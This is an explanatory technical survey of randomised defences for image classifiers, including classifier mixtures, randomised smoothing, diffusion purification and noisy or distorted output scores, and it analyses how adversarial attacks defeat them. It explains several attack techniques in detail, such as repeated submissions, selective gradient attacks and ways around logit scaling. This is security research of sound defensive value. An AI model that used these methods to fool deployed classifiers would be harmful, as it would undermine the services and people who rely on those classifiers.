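In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) measure exactly how much a mixture gains. They name their measure after matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. An attacker facing a mixture plays the same game, because the attack works only if it matches the classifier the defender draws.

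For an input x with true label y, the matching penny gap is

π(x, y) = V(x, y) − S(x, y).

Here V is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change, and S is the highest probability of error that any single change can cause. In the coin-toss example at the start of this section, V is 1 and S is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. The risk of the mixture is

risk of mixture = average risk of its members − expected gap,

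with the members weighted by their probabilities and the gap averaged over all inputs. The formula holds because the average risk of the members is the mean of V, and the risk of the mixture is the mean of S.

Their example has four points in the plane, an attacker who may move a point a distance of up to 1, and classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line. Half of all inputs are the top point, which belongs to class 1. The other three points belong to class 0 and each make up a sixth of the inputs. No line can protect the top point and two of the others. The best lines protect the top point and one other, so their risk is 2/6 = 1/3. The table shows two such lines, which are mirror images of each other.

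| Point | Share of inputs | Line A | Line B | Error of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (0, 1) | 1/2 | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Left (−2.7, 1.1) | 1/6 | Safe | Wrong | 1/2 |
| Right (2.7, 1.1) | 1/6 | Wrong | Safe | 1/2 |
| Bottom (0, −2) | 1/6 | Attacker can fool it | Attacker can fool it | 1/2 |

The mixture has a risk of 3 · 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/4, lower than any single line's. All of the gain comes from the bottom point. The attacker can push it across either line, but pushing it across both would mean moving it up by about 1.05, slightly more than the budget. The gap at that point is 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12, and the mixture's risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

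The gain can be much larger. In one example, a single input lies at the centre of a circle whose radius is the attacker's budget. Each classifier errs only on or beyond one tangent to the circle, and there is a classifier for every tangent. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input to the point where its tangent touches the circle, but that point fools no other classifier. If the defender picks a classifier at random, the attacker succeeds with probability zero, although each classifier used alone has a risk of 1.

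At the other extreme, some mixtures gain nothing. Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score and picks the threshold for "spam" at random. Whatever the threshold, the attacker does best by lowering the score as far as the budget allows. That one change fools the filter at every threshold where any allowed change could, so the gap is zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the gap is also zero for classifiers with parallel boundaries.

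### For two classes, a fixed rule does at least as well

A fixed rule that answers "class 1" only if lines A and B both do has a risk of 0, compared with 1/4 for the random mixture. The top point is safe because the attacker can't change either line's answer there. The left and right points are safe because one of the lines always answers correctly, and the bottom point is safe because the attacker can't fool both lines at once.

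This is an instance of a general theorem in the same paper. For two classes, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart whose risk is no higher. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier gives input x the label 1. For some fixed threshold α between 0 and 1, one such counterpart answers 1 if h(x) > α and 0 otherwise.

For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, the proof is short. Take an input of class 0, and let m be the highest value of h that the attacker can reach. The mixture errs with probability m. A fixed rule errs exactly when its threshold is below m, so a rule with a uniformly random threshold also errs with probability m. The same holds for inputs of class 1. The mixture's risk is therefore the average of the fixed rules' risks, so at least one fixed rule has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

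With three equally likely classifiers, the fixed rules require at least one, two or three votes for class 1. Suppose all three label every unaltered input correctly, and the attacker can fool any one of them but never two with the same change. On the attacked inputs, a random pick errs a third of the time, while a majority vote never errs because two of the three votes are always right.

However, a majority vote is not always the best rule. Suppose half of the inputs belong to each class, and on every input the attacker can fool any two of the three classifiers but never all three.

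| Rule | Error on class 1 | Error on class 0 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Class 1 if at least one classifier votes for it | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Class 1 if at least two do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 1 only if all three do | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The majority vote does worse than the random pick here, while the other two rules do better. The average risk of the three fixed rules is 2/3, as the theorem implies. A risk of 1/2 is still poor, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would do as well.

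Pinot and colleagues, who also consider two classes, find that some mixture beats any fixed classifier. The apparent contradiction with the theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues comes from a difference in the attacker. Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for each alteration and subtract the penalties in their measure of risk, whereas the theorem lets the attacker alter inputs within the budget without penalty. The theorem's attacker seems closer to the usual threat against a deployed filter, because a spammer who can get past the filter has little reason to mind rewording another email.

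A mixture needs to run only one classifier per input, but it may be wrong much more often than the vote it replaces.

### More than two classes

The theorem does not extend to three or more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) describes data for which a random classifier beats every fixed one, including every kind of vote.

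Their argument uses two inputs of different classes that lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. The attacker can change either input into the same point between them. A fixed classifier must give that point a single label, so it can't protect both inputs.

In one of their examples, five equally likely points, each from a different class, form a ring. The attacker can turn two neighbours into the same input, but not two points that aren't neighbours. A fixed classifier can't protect both neighbours in a pair, so it protects at most two of the five points and its risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can instead give each neighbour's label with probability 1/2 on any input they could both become. The attacker then succeeds half the time on every point, so the risk is 1/2.

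With only two classes, the points around such a ring would have to alternate between classes, so the ring would have an even number of points. A fixed classifier could then protect every second point and also reach a risk of 1/2.

The difference can be much larger than 1/10. Suppose there are K equally likely points, each in its own class, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but never three. A fixed classifier can protect only one point, so its risk is at least 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for ten classes. A random classifier can again achieve a risk of 1/2.

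Such patterns may be rare in practice. Under the usual limit on the change to each pixel, the example with K points is impossible for K above 2, because if every two of the points can be changed into the same image, then all of them can be changed into one image. For randomness to help, the overlaps must then contain a ring of an odd number of points, at least five, or such a ring with overlaps and gaps exchanged. Even that doesn't guarantee that randomness helps, since the result also depends on how common each input is.

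If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 16. Few photographs of different things are likely to be that similar. If no images of different classes overlap, some fixed classifier makes no errors under attack, so randomness can't improve on it. The failures of real image classifiers therefore probably come mostly from the limits of the networks developers know how to train. The 2025 result rules out a general proof that randomness is useless, but it gives little reason to expect large gains on ordinary photographs.

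Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a random mixture of networks can never have a higher risk than its worst member, while an ensemble that averages the networks' scores can.

### How often one change fools several networks

The value of a mixture of real networks depends on how often adversarial examples transfer between them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured this on four sets of medical images, with seven networks and seven attacks. For convolutional networks, the older type of image network, examples made for one network and tried on another succeeded 75.5% of the time, and this rose to only 79.0% when the budget grew sixteenfold. For vision transformers, a newer type, the rate was 91.1% to 93.4%.

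Suppose that an adversarial example always fools the network it was made for and fools each of four others 77% of the time. A network picked at random from the five then errs with probability (1 + 4 · 0.77)/5, or about 82%. If the example fools each of the others 92% of the time, the probability is about 94%. Choosing at random among such networks therefore offers little protection, even if the attacker targets only one of them.

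Attackers can also target several networks at once. In the same study, an attack that combined the gradients of several networks came within 1.1% of its success rate against networks the attacker had full access to.

Using networks of different types helps somewhat. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that adversarial examples transferred much less well to some vision transformers and to MLP-Mixer, another type of network, than to convolutional networks. Adversarial training may have the opposite effect. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of other networks more than examples made on ordinary networks did, and the effect was most pronounced when the target was also adversarially trained. This is a difficulty for mixtures like BARRE's, which need members that are robust on their own.

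Transfer tests measure only indirectly how well a mixture would do. They often allow larger changes than robustness tests do, which makes transfer look more common. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), for example, follows common practice in allowing 16 brightness levels, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. But most transfer tests make each example for only one network, whereas an attacker who knows all the members of a mixture can search for a change that works on all of them.

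Dbouk and Shanbhag show how much that search can matter, using three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Transfer was low, as each network correctly labelled about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. Picking one of the three at random gave 43.36% accuracy under the average-loss attack but only 14.88% under ARC, which means that ARC's changes fooled on average more than two and a half of the three networks. For most images, there were changes that fooled most of the networks, but attacks on a single network rarely found them.

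## Repeated attempts against smoothing and purification

A network that adds random noise to each image before labelling it acts as a mixture of a vast number of classifiers, one for each noise pattern. Randomised smoothing labels each image by a vote among many of these classifiers, with a guarantee much like the one for random pivots. Diffusion purification usually uses a single random draw per image and has no such guarantee. An attacker who can submit the same image many times may exploit any randomness that remains in either method.

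### A vote with a certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[ f(x + η) = c ],

where η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. They prove that g gives the same label to every image within a distance R of x, where

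R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common label under noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of noisy copies get one label and 10% another, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64. A distance of 1 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25/255 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

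The proof for two classes considers an attacker who moves the image by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. The worst possible f puts all its errors beyond a flat boundary on the side towards which the attacker moves. The share of correct labels then falls from p₁ to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to Φ(0.28), or 61%. The share reaches one half at a distance of 0.64, the certificate's radius.

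The theorem therefore puts an upper bound on max over δ of Pᵣ[ f(x + δ, r) ≠ y ], which stayed close to 1 under random resizing. No change of up to 0.5 can make the classifier mislabel a single noisy copy more than 39% of the time. As with random pivots, this holds even if the attacker knows the whole algorithm and has unlimited computing power, as long as they do not know the random draw.

However, the certificates cover only small changes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly labelled for changes up to a distance of 0.5, 37% up to 1 and 12% up to 3. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 brightness levels moves it a distance of about 12. Smoothing also reduces ordinary accuracy, to 67% for the classifier with the best result at 0.5 and 44% for the one with the best result at 3.

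The noise has two uses here. It defines g by averaging f over the surroundings of each image, which smooths out small pockets of wrong answers. This g is deterministic, because the probabilities for a given image are fixed. But nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program also uses noise to estimate them, by labelling noisy copies and counting the votes. Only this second use makes the answer vary between runs, and a larger sample reduces the variation. If each copy has a 61% chance of being labelled correctly, a vote of 101 copies is wrong about 1% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 practically never is.

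### Submitting the same image again

An error rate of 1% may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. It calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker only has to notice when an attempt succeeds.

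If a classifier labels the image correctly with probability p on each independent draw, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is 37%. To have a 99% chance of withstanding 1,000 submissions, the classifier would need a p of about 0.99999. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same image doesn't help the attacker.

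Lucas and colleagues compared random smoothing with a deterministic version that resets the random seed before every prediction and so adds the same noise patterns to every image. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the labels into votes of various sizes. The images had no adversarial changes, so the test measured only the effect of repetition. As the number of attempts grew, the fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed level, while the random version's fell below it. This happened at every vote size they tried, including 100 copies, which they give as the original setting.

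Quickselect doesn't have this problem, because an unlucky run only makes it slower, while one can defeat a filter completely. A fixed seed would also expose quickselect to killer lists again.

### What a fixed seed gives up

Lucas and colleagues state the comparison as pᴺ ≤ q, where q is the fixed-seed version's chance of labelling the image correctly. This holds on average over all possible seeds, because the average of q is p, which is never less than pᴺ. It can fail for an individual image once the seed is fixed, because q is then either 0 or 1. If p is 0.9, one seed in ten produces the wrong label. A service using such a seed mislabels the image every time, while one that draws fresh noise usually labels it correctly.

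That average also assumes that the attacker chose the image without regard to the seed and keeps submitting it unchanged. Suppose a spam filter misses each of a spammer's messages with probability 1%. With fresh noise, a message sent to a million mailboxes reaches about 10,000, while with a fixed seed it reaches all or none. But if the seed is fixed, the spammer can test different messages on a private mailbox, find one that gets through after about 100 tries, and then send it to everyone. Fresh noise is worse for a defender who can't tolerate a single failure, but a fixed seed may be worse when the attacker wants many successes.

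Fixing the seed also removes the certificate. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the attacker's choice, but an attacker who knows the fixed patterns can design a change that works against those patterns alone. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that projected gradient descent did about equally well against the fixed and random versions once the vote included five or more copies. They leave open how much knowing the fixed seed helps an attacker.

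They also argue that removing randomness makes defences easier to test. They search small, one- to six-dimensional slices of the space around an image by trying every point on a grid. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence with misleading gradients, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable in these slices, compared with 63% for one run of gradient descent. On an undefended network, the two methods found 98% and 92%. A large gap therefore suggests that a defence makes its weaknesses hard for gradient attacks to find. Grid search is much simpler when each point always gets the same label.

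### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing it in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, a method that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification.

1. Scale the image down slightly in brightness and add random noise: √α · x + √(1 − α) · η, where α sets the amount.
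2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little new noise.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This makes it plausible that the noise removes the effect of an attack, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular image. DiffPure also differs from smoothing because it normally labels a single cleaned copy instead of taking a vote over many noisy ones.

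In the original test, DiffPure was 70.64% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later evaluation found the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated.

Lucas and colleagues varied the number of noise patterns that DiffPure rotated through. Accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% with two and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Since 67% is about three quarters of 88%, they conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning. Their account doesn't explain the remaining 21 percentage points.

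Part of it probably comes from a weak attack. DiffPure's accuracy on untouched images was 89% to 91% in later tests, so an attack that leaves it at 88% has hardly worked. With only three noise patterns, an attacker could compute the effect of a change under all three and search for a change that works against as many of them as possible. The attack failed just as badly against three patterns as against fresh noise, which suggests that it didn't work against noise that changed between steps.

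It is also unclear whether the fixed version of DiffPure removed all the randomness. Lucas and colleagues say that they reset the seed for the initial noise, which they describe as DiffPure's only random component. But DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues designed it, also adds noise during cleaning. If that noise stayed random, the 67% figure comes from a defence that was still partly random.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, separated the two sources of noise. They attacked a version of DiffPure that used a smaller diffusion model and varied what the attacker knew about the random draw. The attacks could change the image by up to 8 brightness levels.

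| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Noise added during cleaning | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise made almost no difference, but knowing all the noise lowered the defence's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Each complete set of noise values makes the defence a fixed classifier, so the 30-point difference is an estimate of the matching penny gap. An attacker who could tailor the change to the draw succeeded on 83% of images, while one who needed a change that works across draws succeeded on 53%. The estimate is rough because both attacks were fairly short. A longer attack without knowledge of the noise lowered accuracy further, from 47.27% to 41.02%.

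In a further test by Liu and colleagues, a single gradient step against 128 known noise patterns at once raised the loss much less than a step against the one pattern in use. They infer that no single direction works well on all patterns, so the randomness adds protection. One gradient step can't establish this, but together with the table it is good evidence that secret noise helps purification against a single attempt. Here Liu and colleagues contradict Lucas and colleagues, who claim that randomness contributes nothing to the robustness of such defences.

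### Purification under repeated attempts

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) tested how much of this protection remains after ten draws per image. The table gives the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

| Attack | Average accuracy over ten draws | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| Gradient descent, averaged over draws | 52.73% | 31.05% |
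| Selective attack | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Even without an attack, ten draws produced at least one wrong label for 23% of images. This effect is large, but smaller than the formula gives when applied to the average accuracy. If every untouched image had p = 0.9098, only 39% would be labeled correctly on all ten draws, and if every image under the selective attack had p = 0.4254, only 0.02% would. The actual shares are much higher because p differs between images. Some are labeled correctly on nearly every draw and others incorrectly on nearly every draw, so repetition mainly affects those in between. Under attack, DiffPure gave about 46% of images a mixture of right and wrong labels.

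Dbouk and Shanbhag found that when an attack on a mixture of networks follows the average gradient, the resulting change may fool none of them. In the selective attack, Wang and colleagues address this weakness by estimating which draws a single change could fool together and giving the gradients from those draws more weight.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu explain the earlier failures differently. They found errors in how previous attacks had computed gradients through the many cleaning steps. After they corrected these errors, an ordinary averaged attack left DiffPure correct on all ten draws for only 17.19% of images. When they judged the attacks by a majority vote of the ten draws instead, the selective attack beat the ordinary one by 3 images out of 256. This makes faulty gradients the more likely explanation for most of the difference, though their sample is small.

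Both groups check ten draws at every step of the search and keep the worst result. Over 100 steps, an image may be tested on up to 1,000 draws, and the attack counts as a success if any one of them fools the classifier. The figures of 17% and 23% are therefore probably too low for an attacker who finishes an image privately and then submits it ten times. They are still close to the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knew all the noise. The comparison is loose because the diffusion models and classifiers differ, but it suggests that a modest number of attempts can cancel most of the benefit of secret noise.

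Purification can weaken a classifier that is already robust. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one adversarially trained network alone had 60.0% accuracy under attack. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy fell to about 52%, and the network classified only about 35% of images correctly on all ten draws. The network alone is deterministic, so its 60.0% would not fall if the attacker submitted the same images again.

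In tests by Kassis and colleagues, a majority vote over ten cleaned copies raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 17.19% to 39.45%. They then made attacks that change neighbouring pixels together. Added noise hides these smooth changes over whole regions less easily than it hides changes to single pixels. They limited the changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a fixed budget per pixel. DiffPure labelled only about 3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, even with a majority vote of 128 copies, because more votes don't help when one change fools most draws.

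### Voting with seeds drawn in advance

A service can remove the randomness without relying on a single seed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing t seeds once, before deployment, and labelling every image by a majority vote over those t seeds.

Suppose that, for every altered version of an image the attacker may use, a random draw gives the wrong label with probability at most 1/2 − m. For any one version, the chance that most of the t seeds give a wrong label shrinks exponentially as t grows. The seeds have to work for all versions at once, so the proof adds up these chances. If there are A versions and we accept a probability δ of drawing a bad set of seeds, it is enough to take

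t = (100/m²) · log(A/δ).

Knowing every seed does not help the attacker if the vote is right on every version of the input that the budget allows. Using a single fixed seed does not guarantee this.

The difficulty is the number of seeds required. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8 brightness levels allows up to 17 settings for each, so A can be as large as 17 to the power 3,072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. With m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million seeds. The factor of 100 is larger than necessary, and a standard bound on majority votes (Hoeffding's inequality) reduces the number to about 435,000, which is still far too many to run for every image. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

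The theorem requires draws that are right more than half the time on every altered version, and a smoothing certificate guarantees this inside its radius. A large enough set of fixed noise patterns could therefore restore the guarantee that a small fixed set loses. Purification has no comparable guarantee, and under attack most of DiffPure's draws are wrong on many images.

Ahmadi and colleagues tried a much smaller vote on a defence that draws three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer at random. The original version draws new filters for each input. They instead fixed 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network for each and took a vote among them. This version's accuracy under gradient descent was 63.02%, compared with 62.49% for the original with a vote over 30 fresh draws. Removing the randomness did not reduce accuracy in this test, but training 11 separate networks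 may have helped for reasons unrelated to the seeds. Both versions also scored higher under AutoAttack than under plain gradient descent, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so a better attack may lower the accuracy of both.

### Seeds computed from the image

Another option is to compute the seed from the image itself with a secret key k:

r = Fₖ(x),

where F is a pseudorandom function, the kind of function that SipHash is meant to be. The same image then always gets the same noise, so submitting it again changes nothing. A new image gets noise that an attacker without the key can't predict, so there is no fixed pattern to design a change against. Kassis and colleagues suggest something related, a purification process with private random behaviour that attackers can't observe, but don't build it. There seem to be no published tests of keyed seeds for classifiers, so what follows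 is reasoning from how they would work.

Keyed seeds stop only exact repetition. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level produces a new seed, so the attacker gets another chance. A CIFAR-10 image has about 6,000 neighbours that differ from it by one such step. If the classifier labels each one correctly with probability 0.99, it labels 100 of them all correctly with probability of about 0.37, the same as for 100 submissions of one image with fresh noise. The service could round the pixel values before computing the seed, so that most near copies share a seed, but the attacker could then look for small changes that cross a rounding boundary.

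| Source of the noise | Same image again | Nearly identical image | Image that has succeeded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time | New chance | New chance | May fail next time |
| One fixed seed | Same answer | Same noise, usually the same answer | Always succeeds |
| Seed from image and secret key | Same answer | New chance | Always succeeds |

An attacker who obtains the key can try near copies privately and submit only one that works. The failed attempts never reach the service, so limiting the number of submissions doesn't help.

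Against an attacker who sees only the service's answers, one fixed seed handles near copies of an image better than keyed seeds do, because every copy gets the same noise. But the attacker also learns more from the answers. If a small change to the image alters the answer, the attacker knows that the change caused it and can build on that change. With keyed seeds or fresh draws, the noise may have caused the difference.

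## Random noise in the scores a classifier returns

Many classifiers run as online services. An attacker can submit images and read the answers, but doesn't have the network's weights and so can't compute gradients. Random noise has worked best in practice against this query-only attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports a defence that lowers a strong attack's success rate from 100% to 43%.

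### Comparing two scores

Services often return a score for every class. The attacker watches the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin falls below zero, the label is wrong. Square Attack, one of the most efficient methods, lowers the margin by trial and error.

1. Change a random square patch of the image, within the budget, and submit the result.
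2. Compare its margin with the lowest margin so far.
3. Keep the change if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the label changes.

On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, this fooled every image that Dashtbani and colleagues tried, after 115 queries on average. Other attacks use the same comparison to estimate a gradient. They move the image x a small distance μ in a random direction u and compute

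(M(x + μu) − M(x))/μ · u,

where M is the margin. Averaged over many directions, this approximates the gradient.

Suppose a change that helps the attacker lowers the true margin from 0.30 to 0.29, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each margin it reports. The attacker might see 0.27 before the change and 0.33 after it, and so undo the change. The difference between two noisy margins has a standard deviation of 0.05 · √2, or about 0.07, which is seven times the true difference. A single comparison is therefore correct only about 56% of the time.

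### The price of averaging

The attacker can submit both images repeatedly and average the answers. With n queries for each image and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is

σ · √(2/n).

For σ = 0.05 and n = 200, this is 0.005, half the true difference of 0.01. The comparison is now correct about 98% of the time, but it takes 400 queries. An attack with 100 such comparisons would take 40,000 queries.

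The attacker needs n = 8(σ/Δ)² queries per image to keep the standard error at half the true difference Δ. Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ therefore quadruples the number of queries. Noise of any fixed size only slows the attacker, because enough queries always average it out.

The attacker can also use fewer queries. A larger change to the image usually makes a larger difference to the margin, and if Δ doubles, n falls to a quarter. The attacker also doesn't need every comparison to be right. Gao and colleagues found that gradient attacks with one random draw per step still succeed, because the errors partly cancel over many steps, and a search that is right 56% of the time can make slow progress in the same way.

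This attacker adapts to what it observes, like McIlroy's comparison function, but it doesn't need to learn anything about the random draws. The network behind the noise is fixed, and each answer reveals a little about it. Random pivots don't have this weakness, because running quickselect again on the same list doesn't help anyone find a slower list.

### Noise in the input

The simplest defence adds random noise to each image before the network scores it. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported that a small amount, added with one line of code, neutralised eight query attacks and was difficult to bypass. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that this overestimated the protection small noise gives, because an attacker can respond with larger steps. The protection depends on the ratio of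 the defender's noise to the attacker's step. When the two were equal, at 0.01, one gradient-estimating attack almost always succeeded.

Larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging gives the attacker only limited help. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the attacker's remaining error, and part of that bound remains however many answers the attacker averages. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defence needs a lower bound. They are right, because an upper bound only limits how large the attacker's error can be.

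In the experiments, averaging helped some attacks and hurt others. With 10,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, Square Attack failed on 30% of images when it used single answers and 12% when it averaged ten. A gradient-estimating attack on ImageNet did slightly worse with averaging because the same number of queries allowed fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and averaging for the attacker, noise alone stopped Square Attack on only 12% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet images.

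Noise was more useful in front of an adversarially trained network, where it raised Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 73% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 89.5% to 87.4%.

Input noise causes some wrong labels for honest users. On ordinary networks, it lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Someone who submits an image once also gets the full noise in the scores, while an attacker can average most of it away by submitting the image 200 times.

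### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues avoid the wrong labels by changing only the scores. Their defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the network's raw scores (logits) by a random positive factor m, drawn anew for each query. For any two classes with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the reported probabilities then satisfy

p₁′/p₂′ = (p₁/p₂)ᵐ.

The order of the classes never changes, so the label stays the same. For two classes with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the service reports 55% for the first class when m is 0.5, 69% when m is 2 and 98% when m is 10. Differences this large hide an improvement of one percentage point.

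The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded against this and earlier random defences, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 10,000 queries each. The columns give the number of answers the attacker averaged for each score.

| Defence | 1 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 79% | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| Noise inside the network | 71% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Noise added to the scores | 66% | 87% | 89% | 84% |
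| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 60% | 62% | 72% | 74% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43% | 76% | 70% | 73% |

Random scaling resisted the attack best, but averaging raised the attack's success against the wider range from 43% to about 75% without extra queries. Success against several defences fell again at 100 answers per score, probably because 10,000 queries then yield only 100 scores. The paper's main test of averaging makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it stops at ten answers, where success against the wider range was still 43%. Dashtbani and colleagues do acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the effect of the randomness.

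An attacker who knows the defence may not need to average the scores. The factor m multiplies every raw score, so it cancels in a ratio of differences. If the three highest raw scores are 4, 3 and 1, the gap between the first two is a third of the gap between the first and the third. With m = 7 the scores become 28, 21 and 7, and the ratio is still a third. The ratio is zero exactly when the top two scores are equal, so an attacker can minimise it instead of the margin, with one query per image. This requires at least three scores with enough digits. The published tests use averaging instead of this method, so the figures in the table may be well below what an attacker could achieve.

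The scaling also makes the scores less useful to honest users. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. With the wider range, 99% of the factors exceed 10, so even a doubtful image usually gets a score near 100%, and the service returns little more than a label. Such scores would tell a doctor little about which diagnoses are uncertain.

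### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues considered a random distortion of the scores and decided against it. Their Dashed Line Defense reports a false margin, computed from the true one by a fixed rule. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 (these are raw scores, not probabilities) and each interval into narrow bands. For a true margin M between 0 and 6, the reported margin is

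- 1.8 + 0.7M in every other band (the upper branch),
- 1.8 − 0.3M in the bands between them (the lower branch).

Suppose the true margin is 4.86, which lies in an upper band, so the service reports 5.20. A small improvement to 4.74 lands in a lower band, and the service reports 0.38, so the attacker keeps the change. From there, the service would report 0.67 for a true margin of 3.78 and 4.36 for one of 3.66. Both look worse than 0.38, so the attacker rejects them. Every true margin between 0 and 4.74 produces a report above 0.38, so the attacker can't make further progress unless a single change flips the label.

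In the random version, the service chooses between the two branches by a coin toss for each query. Fu and colleagues use this version to prove their theorems but advise against deploying it. An attacker can submit the same image until two different answers appear. The larger answer must come from the upper branch, whose value always falls when the true margin falls, so the attacker can follow the larger answers and ignore the rest. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes an expected five queries per image with a fair coin. The correct number is three, because the attacker needs one query to get the first answer and an average of two more to get the other.

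Fu and colleagues tested both versions against four forms of Square Attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the network labels correctly and 2,500 queries per image. For comparison, they also tested input noise and AAA, a 2022 defence that changes the reported margin to follow a fixed wavy curve. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet under each attack.

| Form of the attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA | Dashed line, random | Dashed line, fixed |
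|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| Accepts a worse result half the time | 36.4% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts worse results less often over time | 58.1% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.5% | 36.8% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The random version did as well as the fixed one because none of these attacks repeats a query to compare the answers. Testing with only these attacks would therefore not have revealed the weakness that Fu and colleagues found by reasoning.

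The lowest figure for the fixed version, 60.9%, isn't good evidence of robustness, because the attack that produced it was weak and left even the undefended network at 58.1%. An attack better fitted to a fixed distortion can do more damage, as results for AAA show. Reversing direction when stuck lowered AAA's accuracy from 52.4% to 36.8%. Using a similar attack, Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%.

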